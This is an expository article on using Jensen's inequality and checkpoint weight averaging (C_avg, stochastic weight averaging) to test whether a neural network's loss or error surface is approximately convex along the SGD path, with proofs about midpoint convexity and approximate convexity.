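# Jensen's inequality as a test of whether a neural network's loss surface is nearly convex along the SGD path

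## Loss surfaces, convex functions and Jensen's inequality

The loss surface of a neural network is the network's loss, a number that measures how badly it fits its data, as a function of all its weights. Training moves the weights downhill on this surface. The surface as a whole is not convex, which means roughly that it is not shaped like a single bowl, but several groups of researchers have described the part that training passes through as close to convex. Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, gives a way to check that description with little computation. On a convex surface, the loss at the average of two sets of weights is never higher than the average of their two losses. So one can average two sets of weights from a training run and compare the loss at that point with the average of the two original losses.

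### Weights, loss and error

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for example, passes the pixel values of a picture through several layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (also counted as a weight here), and applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs a score for each class.

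A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, give one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. The survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) discusses a small image classifier with about 1.6 million weights. In *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) train a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million. Averaging two networks of the same design means averaging their lists entry by entry, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between the two points. This is different from running both networks and averaging their outputs.

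The loss of a weight vector w is an average over n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for example xᵢ, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between them. For classifiers, the penalty is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class. The data stay fixed, so L depends only on the weights w.

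The error is the fraction of examples that a classifier gets wrong. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, writes it as the same kind of average, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two classifiers can have the same error but different losses. In a two-class problem, a classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 on every picture has an error of zero, and so does one that gives it 0.99, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. A tiny change in the weights normally changes no answers, so the error is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, and can't guide small adjustments. Training therefore follows the slope of the loss.

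Loss and error can each be measured on the training examples or on a test set, which contains examples from the same source that were not used in training. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, but people mostly care about the error on the test set. The convexity that matters to the training algorithm is that of the training loss, so test error is only indirect evidence about it.

The standard training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes in all the weight directions, and it points steeply uphill. To compute it exactly would take a pass over all the training data for every step, so SGD estimates it from a small random sample, the mini-batch, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

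wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

The vector gₜ is the mini-batch gradient at step t, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. With 50,000 training pictures and mini-batches of 128, one pass through the data takes 391 steps. The mini-batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, but each estimate is noisy, so the weights fluctuate and the loss does not fall at every step. The sequence of weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … is the SGD path, and a checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one step.

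### Convex functions and Jensen's inequality

A set of points is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A solid ball is convex and a ring is not. A function f on a convex set is convex if, for any two points x and y of the set and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

The left side is the height of the surface at a point on the line segment between x and y. The right side is the height, at the same point, of the chord joining the surface at x to the surface at y. A convex function never rises above its chords. The definition involves only points along straight lines, so a function of a million variables is convex exactly when every one-dimensional slice of it is convex. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), a paper on merging networks, uses this fact to reason about loss surfaces.

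Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to any number. Take points x₁ to xₙ and positive shares λ₁ to λₙ that add up to 1. For a convex f,

f(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ) ≤ λ₁f(x₁) + … + λₙf(xₙ).

By Jensen's inequality, a convex function's value at the average of a set of points is at most the average of its values at those points. The Jensen gap is the average of the values minus the value at the average, so it is never negative for a convex function.

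For f(x) = x² and the points 1 and 3 with equal shares, the function's values are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The average of the points is 2, where the function's value is 4, so the mean exceeds this value by a gap of 1. Adding a third point, 5, and keeping the shares equal raises the mean of the values to 35/3, about 11.7, and the value at the average to 9, so the gap grows to about 2.7. With only the points 1 and 3, but shares of three quarters and one quarter, the mean value is 3 and the value at the weighted average of 1.5 is 2.25, so the gap is 0.75. The gap is always zero for a straight-line function, and all these gaps change sign for −x².

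For smooth functions, convexity can also be described in terms of curvature. A function of one variable is convex on an interval where its second derivative is never negative. For a function of many variables, the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, replaces the single second derivative. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular principal directions, positive where the surface bends upward and negative where it bends downward. Weissmann proves that a function is convex on a convex region if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in that region. The converse holds on the whole space and, by the same argument, on any convex region that has some thickness in every direction.

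The thickness of the set of weights matters because the loss can be convex on a set confined to a few directions while the surface curves downward in directions outside the set. For example, the saddle-shaped function x² − y² has a Hessian with eigenvalues 2 and −2 at every point, but along the line y = 0 it equals x², which is convex.

The loss of a ReLU network has kinks where the Hessian does not exist. Such a loss can fail to be convex even if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere else. For example, −|x| has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its peak, but it is not convex because chords that cross the peak lie below the function.

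### What convexity gives to training

On a convex surface, every local minimum is a global minimum. Suppose that w is a local minimum and that some other point v has a lower loss. The chord from w to v then slopes downward. The surface lies on or below the chord, so points arbitrarily close to w have a lower loss than w, which contradicts the assumption that w is a local minimum. If the convex loss is also smooth, every point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum.

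Convexity also makes it possible to prove that SGD works, and the proof uses Jensen's inequality itself. Bu and colleagues set out a short version. Let m be a minimiser of the loss, D the distance from the starting point to m, and G² a bound on the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradients. Expanding the square of the distance to m after one step gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − m‖² = ‖wₜ − m‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − m) + η²‖gₜ‖².

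On average gₜ is the true gradient, and a convex function lies above its tangent planes, so the middle product is on average at least L(wₜ) − L(m), the excess loss at step t. Each step therefore cuts the expected squared distance by at least 2η times the excess loss, apart from a noise term of at most η²G². Squared distance starts at D² and cannot fall below zero. Add up T steps, divide by 2ηT, and the mean excess loss along the path comes out, in expectation, at no more than

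D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

This bounds the average of the losses but doesn't show which weights to keep. The last weights are not a safe choice, since the noise may just have raised their loss. On a convex surface, by Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged weights is at most the average of the losses, so the bound also applies to the averaged weights. Weissmann gives the same reason for stating the guarantee for an average of the iterates, whereas the corresponding theorem for gradient descent without noise covers the last iterate directly.

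With the best constant learning rate, η = D/(G√T), the bound becomes DG/√T, so quadrupling the number of steps halves it. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* gives the special case D ≤ 1 and G = 1, where the expected excess loss of the averaged weights after T steps is at most 1/√T.

Without convexity, the guarantees are much weaker. For a smooth loss that is bounded below, Weissmann shows that, with suitable learning rates, the gradient becomes small somewhere along the run. The gradient can be small at a good minimum, but also at a poor local minimum, at a saddle point (where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others), or on a wide plateau where progress is very slow.

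### Why the whole surface is not convex

None of these guarantees applies directly to a neural network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes training as a search on a high-dimensional, non-convex surface, and nobody in the field disputes this. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) attributes the non-convexity to the mapping from weights to outputs. The usual loss functions are convex in the network's output, but the output is not a linear function of the weights, because weights in successive layers multiply one another and the results pass through nonlinear functions.

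Multiplying just two weights can make a loss non-convex. Suppose a network outputs u·v·x and is trained with squared error on a single example, with input 1 and target 1. The loss is (uv − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their average, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. The Jensen gap is therefore −1, and a single negative gap rules out convexity. The Hessian at (0, 0) has eigenvalues 2 and −2, and the negative eigenvalue also rules out convexity.

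A more general argument works for practically every network with hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Pick two units in the same hidden layer and exchange them, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order, so the network computes exactly the same function and has exactly the same loss. The weight vector, however, is now a different point in space. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* gives an example small enough to check by hand, a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units:

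| | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 · ReLU(x + 1) | −1 · ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 |
| Units swapped | −1 · ReLU(x) | +1 · ReLU(x + 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the weights | 0 · ReLU(x + ½) | 0 · ReLU(x + ½) | 0 | 0 |

The training targets are 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, and both networks fit them exactly. Averaging the two networks' weights cancels the outgoing weights +1 and −1, so the averaged network outputs zero everywhere and its mean squared error is ½. The Jensen gap, which is the average of the two networks' losses minus the loss of the averaged network, is 0 − ½ = −½.

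A layer of ten units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. For a network with several hidden layers, *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) gives the number of orderings as the product of the factorials of the layer widths, provided that no two units in a layer are identical. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, have the same symmetry in their filters (*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, 2023).

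The loss cannot be convex, because wide layers would then be pointless for every task, and they are not. Averaging a network's weights over every ordering of the units in one hidden layer gives all those units the same incoming and outgoing weights, so the layer can do no more than a single unit could. If the loss were convex, then by Jensen's inequality this collapsed network would fit the data at least as well as the original.

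The average of a trained network and its reordered copy usually has a higher loss than the original, though not if the two exchanged units were identical, since the reordering then changes nothing. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the straight line between a trained network and a permuted version of it tends to cross a high loss barrier. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at its two ends. This gap is typically largest at the midpoint.

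### Near the path

The swap argument compares points that lie far apart. In the two-unit example, the distance between the original and its copy is √10, about 3.2, while each weight vector has length √5, about 2.2. A training run that is settling near one of the copies does not ordinarily move to the other, so the shape of the loss surface between them is poor evidence about its shape along the run's path.

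In the two-weight loss (uv − 1)², the size of a convexity violation can depend strongly on the distance between the points compared. The minimisers lie along the curved valley where uv = 1. Two nearby minimisers, (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1), have an average with a loss of about 0.00008, so the gap is still negative and the surface is still not convex there. But this violation is about twelve thousand times smaller than the one between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and might be too small to affect an algorithm working with noisy gradients.

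Researchers have claimed for some years that something similar holds for real networks. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), which introduced stochastic weight averaging (averaging the weights of many checkpoints collected at a high or cyclical learning rate), calls loss surfaces "approximately convex" over the trajectory of SGD. Sharma and colleagues call SGD's training trajectories "convex-like", and Bu and colleagues write that deep learning "quickly becomes weakly convex" after a short period of training. Huang and Deng describe a Hessian with many negative eigenvalues at points of high error and a mostly positive spectrum at solutions of low error, which is consistent with these claims. The loss surface is certainly not convex as a whole, but it could still be nearly convex in the small region that SGD passes through.

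## The gap between the mean error and the error of the averaged weights

Four researchers at Cornell University turned Jensen's inequality into a measurement on real networks. Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning with Weight Averaging*, took pairs of checkpoints from the later part of a training run and compared the test error of their average with the average of their test errors. (They renamed the paper *There are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* for its publication in 2019.) For two checkpoints w₁ and w₂, they defined

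C_avg(w₁, w₂) = ½Err(w₁) + ½Err(w₂) − Err(½w₁ + ½w₂)

where Err(w) is the error on the test set of the network with weights w. C_avg is therefore the Jensen gap of the test error for two points with equal shares. Suppose that two checkpoints get 12% and 13% of the test images wrong, and that the network with their averaged weights gets 11.3% wrong. C_avg is then 12.5 − 11.3 = 1.2 percentage points. The averaged network does not have to beat both checkpoints for the gap to be positive. With an error of 12.2% it would be worse than the better checkpoint, and C_avg would still be 0.3.

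A companion quantity replaces the averaged network with an ensemble:

C_ens(w₁, w₂) = ½Err(w₁) + ½Err(w₂) − Err(ensemble of w₁ and w₂)

The ensemble runs both networks on every image and averages their outputs, which takes twice the computation of a single network. It never uses the weights halfway between w₁ and w₂, so C_ens does not depend on the shape of the surface between them. C_ens depends instead on how much the two networks' mistakes differ, because averaging the outputs can partly cancel mistakes the networks don't share.

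### The experiment

The Cornell group was working on semi-supervised learning, in which only some training examples have labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They kept the labels of 4,000 training images, treated the other 46,000 as unlabelled, and trained a 13-layer convolutional network on these data in three ways.

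Supervised training lowers the cross-entropy on the 4,000 labelled images and ignores the rest. The Π model adds a penalty that needs no labels. It passes each image through the network twice, with different random shifts, flips and dropped-out units, and penalises the difference between the two outputs. Mean Teacher uses a similar penalty, but compares the network with a "teacher", a second network whose weights are a running average of the first one's. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) explains that such penalties let a network learn from unlabelled images because a small, realistic change to an image should not alter its class.

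Because of these penalties, SGD descends a different loss surface under each method, but C_avg uses the same test error for all three.

Training ran for 180 epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training data). The learning rate started at 0.1 and followed a cosine curve down to about 0.005. The group then added five cycles of 30 epochs. In each cycle the learning rate jumped back to about 0.019, its value at epoch 150, and repeated its descent. They took the weights every three epochs from epoch 180 to epoch 330, which makes 51 checkpoints, and drew random pairs from these. Some pairs came from the same cycle and others from opposite ends of the 150 epochs.

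### What they found

The networks were still changing at the end of the ordinary schedule, before the cycles began. Between epochs 170 and 180, the predicted class changed for 7.1% and 6.1% of the test images under the two semi-supervised methods, compared with 3.9% under supervised training. The semi-supervised checkpoints disagreed enough that combining them was worth trying.

Over the semi-supervised pairs, C_avg was 1.2 ± 0.2 percentage points and C_ens was 0.9 ± 0.2, so averaging the weights did at least as well as the ensemble, with half the computation at test time. At epoch 180, the error was about 11.4% for the Mean Teacher network and about 12.6% for the Π model, so averaging two checkpoints removed roughly a tenth of the mistakes.

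Athiwaratkun and colleagues also plotted C_avg against the distance between the two weight vectors for each pair. On their conference poster, the distances run from 0 to a little over 40 and the gaps from 0 to about 2 points. The gap grows with distance, and semi-supervised pairs lie farther apart and gain more from averaging than supervised pairs. Distance does not fully explain the gap, however. In the first version of the paper, the Π model and Mean Teacher had similar distances between checkpoints, yet the gap was often smaller for Mean Teacher.

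From the plot they drew a conclusion about the surface. C_avg is "mostly positive", they wrote, and so the error surface is approximately convex in the region that SGD traverses late in training. The first version reached the same conclusion from a broader test. It took checkpoints from the second half of training and combined many of them at a time, with random shares α₁ to αₙ adding up to 1:

C(α) = Σ αᵢ Err(wᵢ) − Err(Σ αᵢ wᵢ)

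Each checkpoint's share of the average was drawn at random, with all possible sets of shares equally likely. The gap was above zero in almost every draw for all three training methods. This tests more than midpoints, because unequal shares can give a point anywhere among the checkpoints, but it still covers only combinations of weights that one run visited.

An exactly convex function allows no negative gap, so the words "mostly" and "almost all" limit the claim to approximate convexity. The claim has no stated limit on how large or how frequent the exceptions could be before the surface no longer counted as approximately convex. It is also unclear whether positive gaps can establish convexity, since functions that are not convex can have them too.

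The paper uses the idea again to explain a disappointing result. One variant of Mean Teacher switched, at epoch 150, to a teacher whose weights were an equally weighted average of checkpoints. The student did about as well as before, even though the averaged weights gave a more accurate teacher. The paper conjectures that training had by then reached "a convex region of test error", where a better teacher no longer makes much difference, but it gives no separate measurement of convexity to support this.

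### Stochastic weight averaging

The claim about convexity was not new in this paper. Two of its authors, Izmailov and Wilson, had made it a few months earlier in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, the paper on stochastic weight averaging (SWA). The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, either to the end or for about three quarters of the normal number of epochs.
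2. Continue with SGD, but keep the learning rate at a fairly high constant value, or move it up and down in cycles.
3. Save the weights at the end of every epoch if the rate is constant, or at the lowest point of every cycle if it is not, and fold them into a running average, w_SWA ← (n·w_SWA + w)/(n + 1), where n is the number of weight vectors already in the average.
4. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and spread, pass the training data through the averaged network once more to measure these statistics afresh.

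The running average never feeds back into training. It requires storing one extra copy of the weights, takes almost no extra time, and produces a single network.

On the image collection ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of a ready-trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from 76.15% to 76.97%. That gain is measured against the network before SWA, whereas a Jensen gap is measured against the checkpoints that went into the average. Another experiment in the paper comes much closer to a Jensen gap. A large network was trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, at a constant learning rate of 0.05 for 300 epochs, and its weights were averaged from epoch 140 onwards. The individual checkpoints had an accuracy of about 65% and the network with the averaged weights had 81.7%, a gap in error of more than 16 points.

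To explain such gains, the SWA paper borrows a model of SGD from Stephan Mandt and colleagues. Under strong simplifying assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate behaves like random draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on a minimum of the loss. In d dimensions, nearly all such draws lie about √d standard deviations from the centre, so SGD would keep moving around the minimum without reaching it. The average of k independent draws lies only about √(d/k) standard deviations from the centre, so the average of 25 checkpoints would be about five times closer than a single checkpoint.

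Athiwaratkun and colleagues took this model further. Their scatter plot suggested averaging points that lie far apart, so they used longer cycles and collected checkpoints throughout each cycle instead of only at its end, a variant they called fast-SWA. Most of the added checkpoints come from times when the learning rate is high and are individually worse. In the Gaussian model, the variance of a draw is proportional to the learning rate. With n checkpoints from a rate η₁ and m from a higher rate η₂, the expected squared distance of the average from the minimum is proportional to

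(nη₁ + mη₂)/(n + m)²

which is below η₁/n, the value without the added checkpoints, whenever m > n(η₂/η₁ − 2). In the 30-epoch cycles the highest rate is about 3.8 times the lowest, so fewer than two extra checkpoints per cycle would be enough on average, and fast-SWA adds nine. The prediction held up in practice. With 4,000 labels and Mean Teacher, the error at epoch 240 was 10.95% with SWA and 10.34% with fast-SWA, and by epoch 1,200 it had fallen to 9.38% and 9.05%.

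### Why the authors wanted convexity

The Gaussian model assumes that the loss around the minimum is bowl-shaped. An older theory of averaging seemed to give a stronger result. David Ruppert proposed averaging the iterates of stochastic algorithms in 1988, and Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky analysed the method in 1992. The SWA paper cites Polyak and Juditsky's result that averaging achieves the best possible convergence rate among stochastic gradient algorithms.

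*Optimal non-asymptotic bound of the Ruppert-Polyak averaging without strong convexity* (2017) explains this optimality. For strongly convex problems, where the curvature stays above some positive number in every direction, the error of the average after n steps shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no method can improve on this rate for the whole class of such problems. The remaining variance also attains the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity from noisy data. The classical theorem is asymptotic, meaning it describes the limit of very many steps and gives no bound for a run of a given length.

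For non-convex problems, *Analysis of Schedule-Free Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) lists, in general, only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, so averaging does not restore the guarantee. Izmailov and his co-authors wrote that the proof relies on convexity and that there are in general no convergence guarantees without it. To address this, they claimed that the loss is approximately convex along the SGD path.

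The theorem does not fit SWA exactly. *Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates* (Kushner and Yang, 1993) summarises its condition that the learning rate must go to zero, but more slowly than 1/n. SWA deliberately keeps the rate from going to zero. This does no harm on a quadratic bowl, because the noise pushes the weights equally to all sides and the average still settles on the minimum. On a convex surface that is steeper on one side than on the other, the average can settle slightly away from the minimum.

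The guarantee also applies to the training loss, while the benefit reported in the SWA paper was mostly in the test error. In its comparison on CIFAR-100 with a 164-layer network, the SWA solution had a slightly higher training loss than the ordinary SGD solution, but its test error was 1.5 points lower. The higher training loss is compatible with convexity, since ordinary SGD ends with a low learning rate and can reach a lower training loss than any of the checkpoints that SWA averages. But the lower test error does not by itself confirm the convex theory, because, as the SWA paper states, SWA can improve generalisation even where the loss is locally non-convex.

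Theorists who study weight averaging still make a similar assumption. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), a paper on averaging language-model checkpoints, assumes in its analysis that the validation loss is quadratic and convex in the region containing the checkpoints.

Both 2018 papers cite *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) as evidence that the surface is approximately convex along the SGD path. In that paper, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe measured the loss on the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones. SGD does not travel along that line, and most of the line is far from the region where training ends. The measurements of C_avg between late checkpoints are therefore more direct evidence about that region than the 2014 results.

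## What a positive gap proves about convexity

Athiwaratkun and colleagues justified C_avg as a proxy for convexity by writing that if it is at least zero for any pair of points, then "by Jensen's inequality the error function is convex". Textbooks now state Jensen's inequality as the claim that a convex function never has a negative gap. The test needs the converse, that a function whose gaps are never negative must be convex. The converse is true for practically every function used outside pure mathematics, but only if the gap is non-negative for all pairs of points in a region, and an experiment can measure only some of those pairs.

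### From midpoints to whole chords

C_avg compares the surface with the chord only at the midpoint, whereas convexity concerns the whole chord. Midpoint convexity is the weaker property that the value halfway between any two points is at most the mean of their two values. *Sur les fonctions convexes et les inégalités entre les valeurs moyennes* (Jensen, 1906) defines convex functions by midpoint convexity and derives the general inequality from it, so it already contains the converse that the test needs.

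The simplest proof works by repeated halving. Suppose f is midpoint convex, and let m be the point halfway between x and y, so that f(m) ≤ ½f(x) + ½f(y). The point a quarter of the way from x to y is halfway between x and m. Therefore

f(¾x + ¼y) ≤ ½f(x) + ½f(m) ≤ ¾f(x) + ¼f(y).

The same step works for the three-quarter point, then for the eighths and so on. After k rounds, the inequality holds at every multiple of 1/2ᵏ along the chord. These fractions get arbitrarily close to any λ between 0 and 1, so if f is continuous, the inequality holds for every λ.

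Jensen first proved the inequality for equally weighted averages of many points, using a trick he took from Cauchy. Applying the midpoint inequality to two midpoints gives the inequality for four points, and repeating this step gives it for any power of two. For three points with average a, he used a as the fourth point. The average of the four is still a, so f(a) ≤ ¼[f(x₁) + f(x₂) + f(x₃) + f(a)], and collecting the f(a) terms gives f(a) ≤ ⅓[f(x₁) + f(x₂) + f(x₃)]. Listing some points more than once gives unequal rational weights, and continuity again extends the result to irrational weights.

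Midpoint convexity implies convexity under conditions much weaker than continuity. Jensen proved that a midpoint convex function with a finite upper bound on an interval is continuous there. *Continuity of functions which are convex with respect to means* (Zgraja, 2003) cites a stronger 1915 result by Bernstein and Doetsch, which requires an upper bound only near a single point. *On Convex Functions* (Blumberg, 1919) and *Sur les fonctions convexes mesurables* (Sierpiński, 1920) showed that measurability is also enough, a condition so weak that constructing a function without it requires the axiom of choice.

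Such functions exist. *Category-measure duality* (2016) explains that a midpoint convex function is continuous either everywhere or nowhere, and that the discontinuous kind can be built from a Hamel basis, a set of numbers whose rational multiples add up to each real number in exactly one way. Some of these functions have a gap of zero for every pair of points but are not convex. They don't undermine the test, because the loss of an ordinary neural network is a continuous function of its weights.

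### Pairs that nobody measured

The halving proof uses the midpoint m as one end of the next pair. The 2018 test with C_avg did not do this, because it drew its pairs from 51 checkpoints (1,275 possible pairs), and the midpoints of those pairs are not checkpoints.

*Testing convexity of functions over finite domains* (Belovs, Blais and Bommireddi, 2019) gives the condition under which some convex function on the whole space takes a given list of values at a finite set of points. Whenever one of the points is a weighted average of others, its value must be at most the same weighted average of their values. Fifty-one checkpoints in a space of a million dimensions are practically certain to be in general position, so the midpoint of two checkpoints is a weighted average of those two and of no other measured points. The condition is then met exactly when none of the 1,275 gaps is negative, and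 in that case some convex function agrees with all 1,326 measured values, at the checkpoints and at the midpoints.

Infinitely many non-convex functions also fit the measurements. Adding a narrow spike to a convex function that fits them, anywhere away from the measured points, changes no measurement. So if every measured gap is non-negative, the loss surface may be convex, but this does not prove that it is.

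A negative gap is far more informative, because a single one refutes convexity on every convex region that contains the pair, whatever the gaps for other pairs. But the gap must be clearly negative if the claim is about error on new images and not only on one test set. Suppose that on 7% of 10,000 test images, some of the three networks (the two checkpoints and the averaged network) are right and others are wrong. The standard error of the gap is then at most √(0.07/10,000), or about 0.26 percentage points, so a gap of −0.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

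Positive gaps can at least limit how common negative ones are likely to be. Let p be the share of pairs in the population with a negative gap. The chance that n independent random pairs include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n (the rule of three) because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 independent pairs without a negative gap, one can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of all pairs have one. The bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, whereas exact convexity requires that no pair has a negative gap.

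However, the pairs from one training run are not independent. Each of the 51 checkpoints belongs to 50 pairs, so a single checkpoint with an unusually high error raises 50 gaps. At most 25 pairs can avoid sharing a checkpoint. With n = 25 the bound is 11%, whereas treating all 1,275 pairs as independent would give 0.2%. Even 25 separate pairs are not independent, since successive checkpoints are only three epochs apart on the same path. They also share the same initial weights, so a claim about training runs in general must be based on the number of runs rather than pairs. Three runs without a negative gap would still be compatible, at the same confidence, with negative gaps in up to 63% of runs.

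The rule of three also applies only to pairs of checkpoints, while the theorem is about all pairs of points in a convex region, and SGD visits almost none of that region.

According to *On the stability of almost convex functions*, a function of one variable is close to a convex function almost everywhere if the convexity inequality, with some fixed allowance, holds for all pairs of points except a set of measure zero. A random sample almost never includes a pair from such a set, so if it contains even one exception beyond the allowance, exceptions are almost certainly more common than the theorem permits. Mostly positive gaps therefore meet the theorem's condition only if the negative ones are within the allowance.

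### Why classification error cannot be convex

The Cornell group measured classification error, which on 10,000 test images can take only 10,001 values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. A function with finitely many values on a convex region that excludes its boundary can be convex only if it is constant there, so classification error is not literally convex on any such region where it varies.

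The proof is short. Let M be the highest error in the region and w a point where the error equals M. There is such a point because the error takes only finitely many values. Since the region is open, w + d and w − d both lie in it for every small enough step d. Their midpoint is w, so midpoint convexity gives

M = Err(w) ≤ ½Err(w + d) + ½Err(w − d).

Neither error on the right can exceed M, so both must equal M. The error is therefore M throughout a small ball around w. For any other point v in the region, the whole segment from w to v keeps some minimum distance from the boundary, so balls of one fixed size around its points all fit inside the region. Repeating the argument along the segment reaches v in a finite number of steps, so the error is M at v and hence throughout the region.

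For C_avg, a positive gap means that the classification error at the midpoint differs from the mean error at the two checkpoints, so the error is not constant. By the argument above, it is then not convex on any open convex region that contains both checkpoints. A gap of +1.2 points therefore rules out convexity of the classification error as surely as a gap of −1.2 does.

The argument works only if the region is open, because on a segment that includes its end points, a function equal to 12% at both ends and 11% everywhere between them is convex. A real network's error doesn't normally jump at a checkpoint like this, because it is flat almost everywhere and so stays the same for a short distance along the segment.

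The test makes more sense as a test of a function smoother than the error, such as the error averaged over small random changes to the weights, which varies continuously. The error can also be treated as a convex function rounded to the nearest 0.01 points. Rounding moves each value by at most 0.005 points, so the rounded function violates the midpoint inequality by at most 0.01 points, or one test image. The error could therefore be very nearly convex even though it is never exactly convex.

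The other candidate is the loss, which is what matters to SGD. Testing its convexity requires measuring the loss itself, because the gap in error and the gap in loss can have opposite signs. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w, answers "yes" to an input x when w + x is positive, and uses the logistic function to turn w + x into a probability. It is given two examples: x = −0.5, where the right answer is "yes", and x = 0.5, where it is "no". The cross-entropy loss is convex in w. The classifier gets one of the two examples wrong at w = −1 and at w = 1, and both wrong at w = 0, so the gap in error is 50 − 100 = −50 points. The loss is 1.09 at both ends and 0.97 in the middle, so the gap in loss is +0.11. A negative gap in error therefore doesn't prove that the loss is non-convex, and a positive one is only indirect evidence that the gap in loss is positive.

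### Putting a number on "approximately convex"

Hyers and Ulam (1952), in *Approximately convex functions*, defined a function as ε-convex if it violates the convexity inequality by at most ε for any weighted average of any two points. They proved that such a function always lies within a constant times ε of a convex function, where the constant depends only on the number of dimensions.

C_avg tests midpoints only, and Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (1998), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and Estimating the Size of Convex Hulls*, proved the version of the theorem that fits it. Suppose that for all x and y in a convex region of n dimensions

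f(½x + ½y) ≤ ½f(x) + ½f(y) + ε,

and that f does not shoot up to infinity on any closed and bounded part of the region. Then there is a convex function g that differs from f by at most ½κ(n)ε at every point, with

κ(n) = ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 + n/2^⌊log₂ n⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. No smaller constant works for all functions.

The logarithm comes from repeated halving. The loss at the midpoint of two points exceeds the average of their losses by at most ε. The average of four points is the midpoint of two midpoints, so the bound becomes 2ε, and for 2ᵏ points it is kε. In n dimensions, any weighted average of points equals a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them, so about log₂ n rounds of halving are enough. Unequal weights add at most another 2ε.

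In a later paper, *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants in a Theorem*, Dilworth, Howard and Roberts also found the best constant for the original definition, with all shares. The two formulas give the following maximum distances to the nearest convex function:

| Number of weights | Inequality tested at midpoints | Inequality tested for all shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 ε | 0.50 ε |
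| 1,000 | 5.98 ε | 4.99 ε |
| 1 million | 10.95 ε | 9.98 ε |
| 124 million | 14.42 ε | 13.46 ε |
| 1 trillion | 20.91 ε | 19.95 ε |

The theorem is informative only if ε is small, even though the factor is only about 11 for a million weights. Suppose the error stays between 10% and 14% throughout some region. Any function with that range, however rugged, is within 2 percentage points of the constant function 12%, which is convex. The theorem improves on this only if 10.95ε is less than 2 percentage points, so no pair in the region may violate the inequality by more than about 0.18 percentage points, or 18 test images in 10,000.

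The phrase "approximately convex" means nothing without a value for ε. Dilworth and colleagues point out that every function with values between 0 and 1 satisfies the inequality with ε = 1, so every classifier's error surface is approximately convex with that ε.

The constant is smaller if the claim covers only weighted averages of the 51 checkpoints, rather than the whole region around the path. These averages lie in a space of at most 50 dimensions, where the midpoint constant is 3.78, so violations of up to 0.53 points would be acceptable in the example above. This narrower claim is also closer to what the experiment sampled.

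Measurements can rule out closeness to a convex function, but cannot confirm it. If f is within δ of a convex function, no gap can be below −2δ. A gap of −0.4 points therefore shows that every convex function differs from f by at least 0.2 points somewhere. An upper bound on the distance from f to a convex function requires the inequality to hold within ε for all pairs, including unmeasured ones.

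Assuming a limit on the surface's steepness does not remove the dependence on dimension either. *On the size of approximately convex sets in normed spaces* constructs, in every infinite-dimensional normed space, an approximately convex function whose value never changes by more than the distance moved, but which is not within any finite distance of a convex function.

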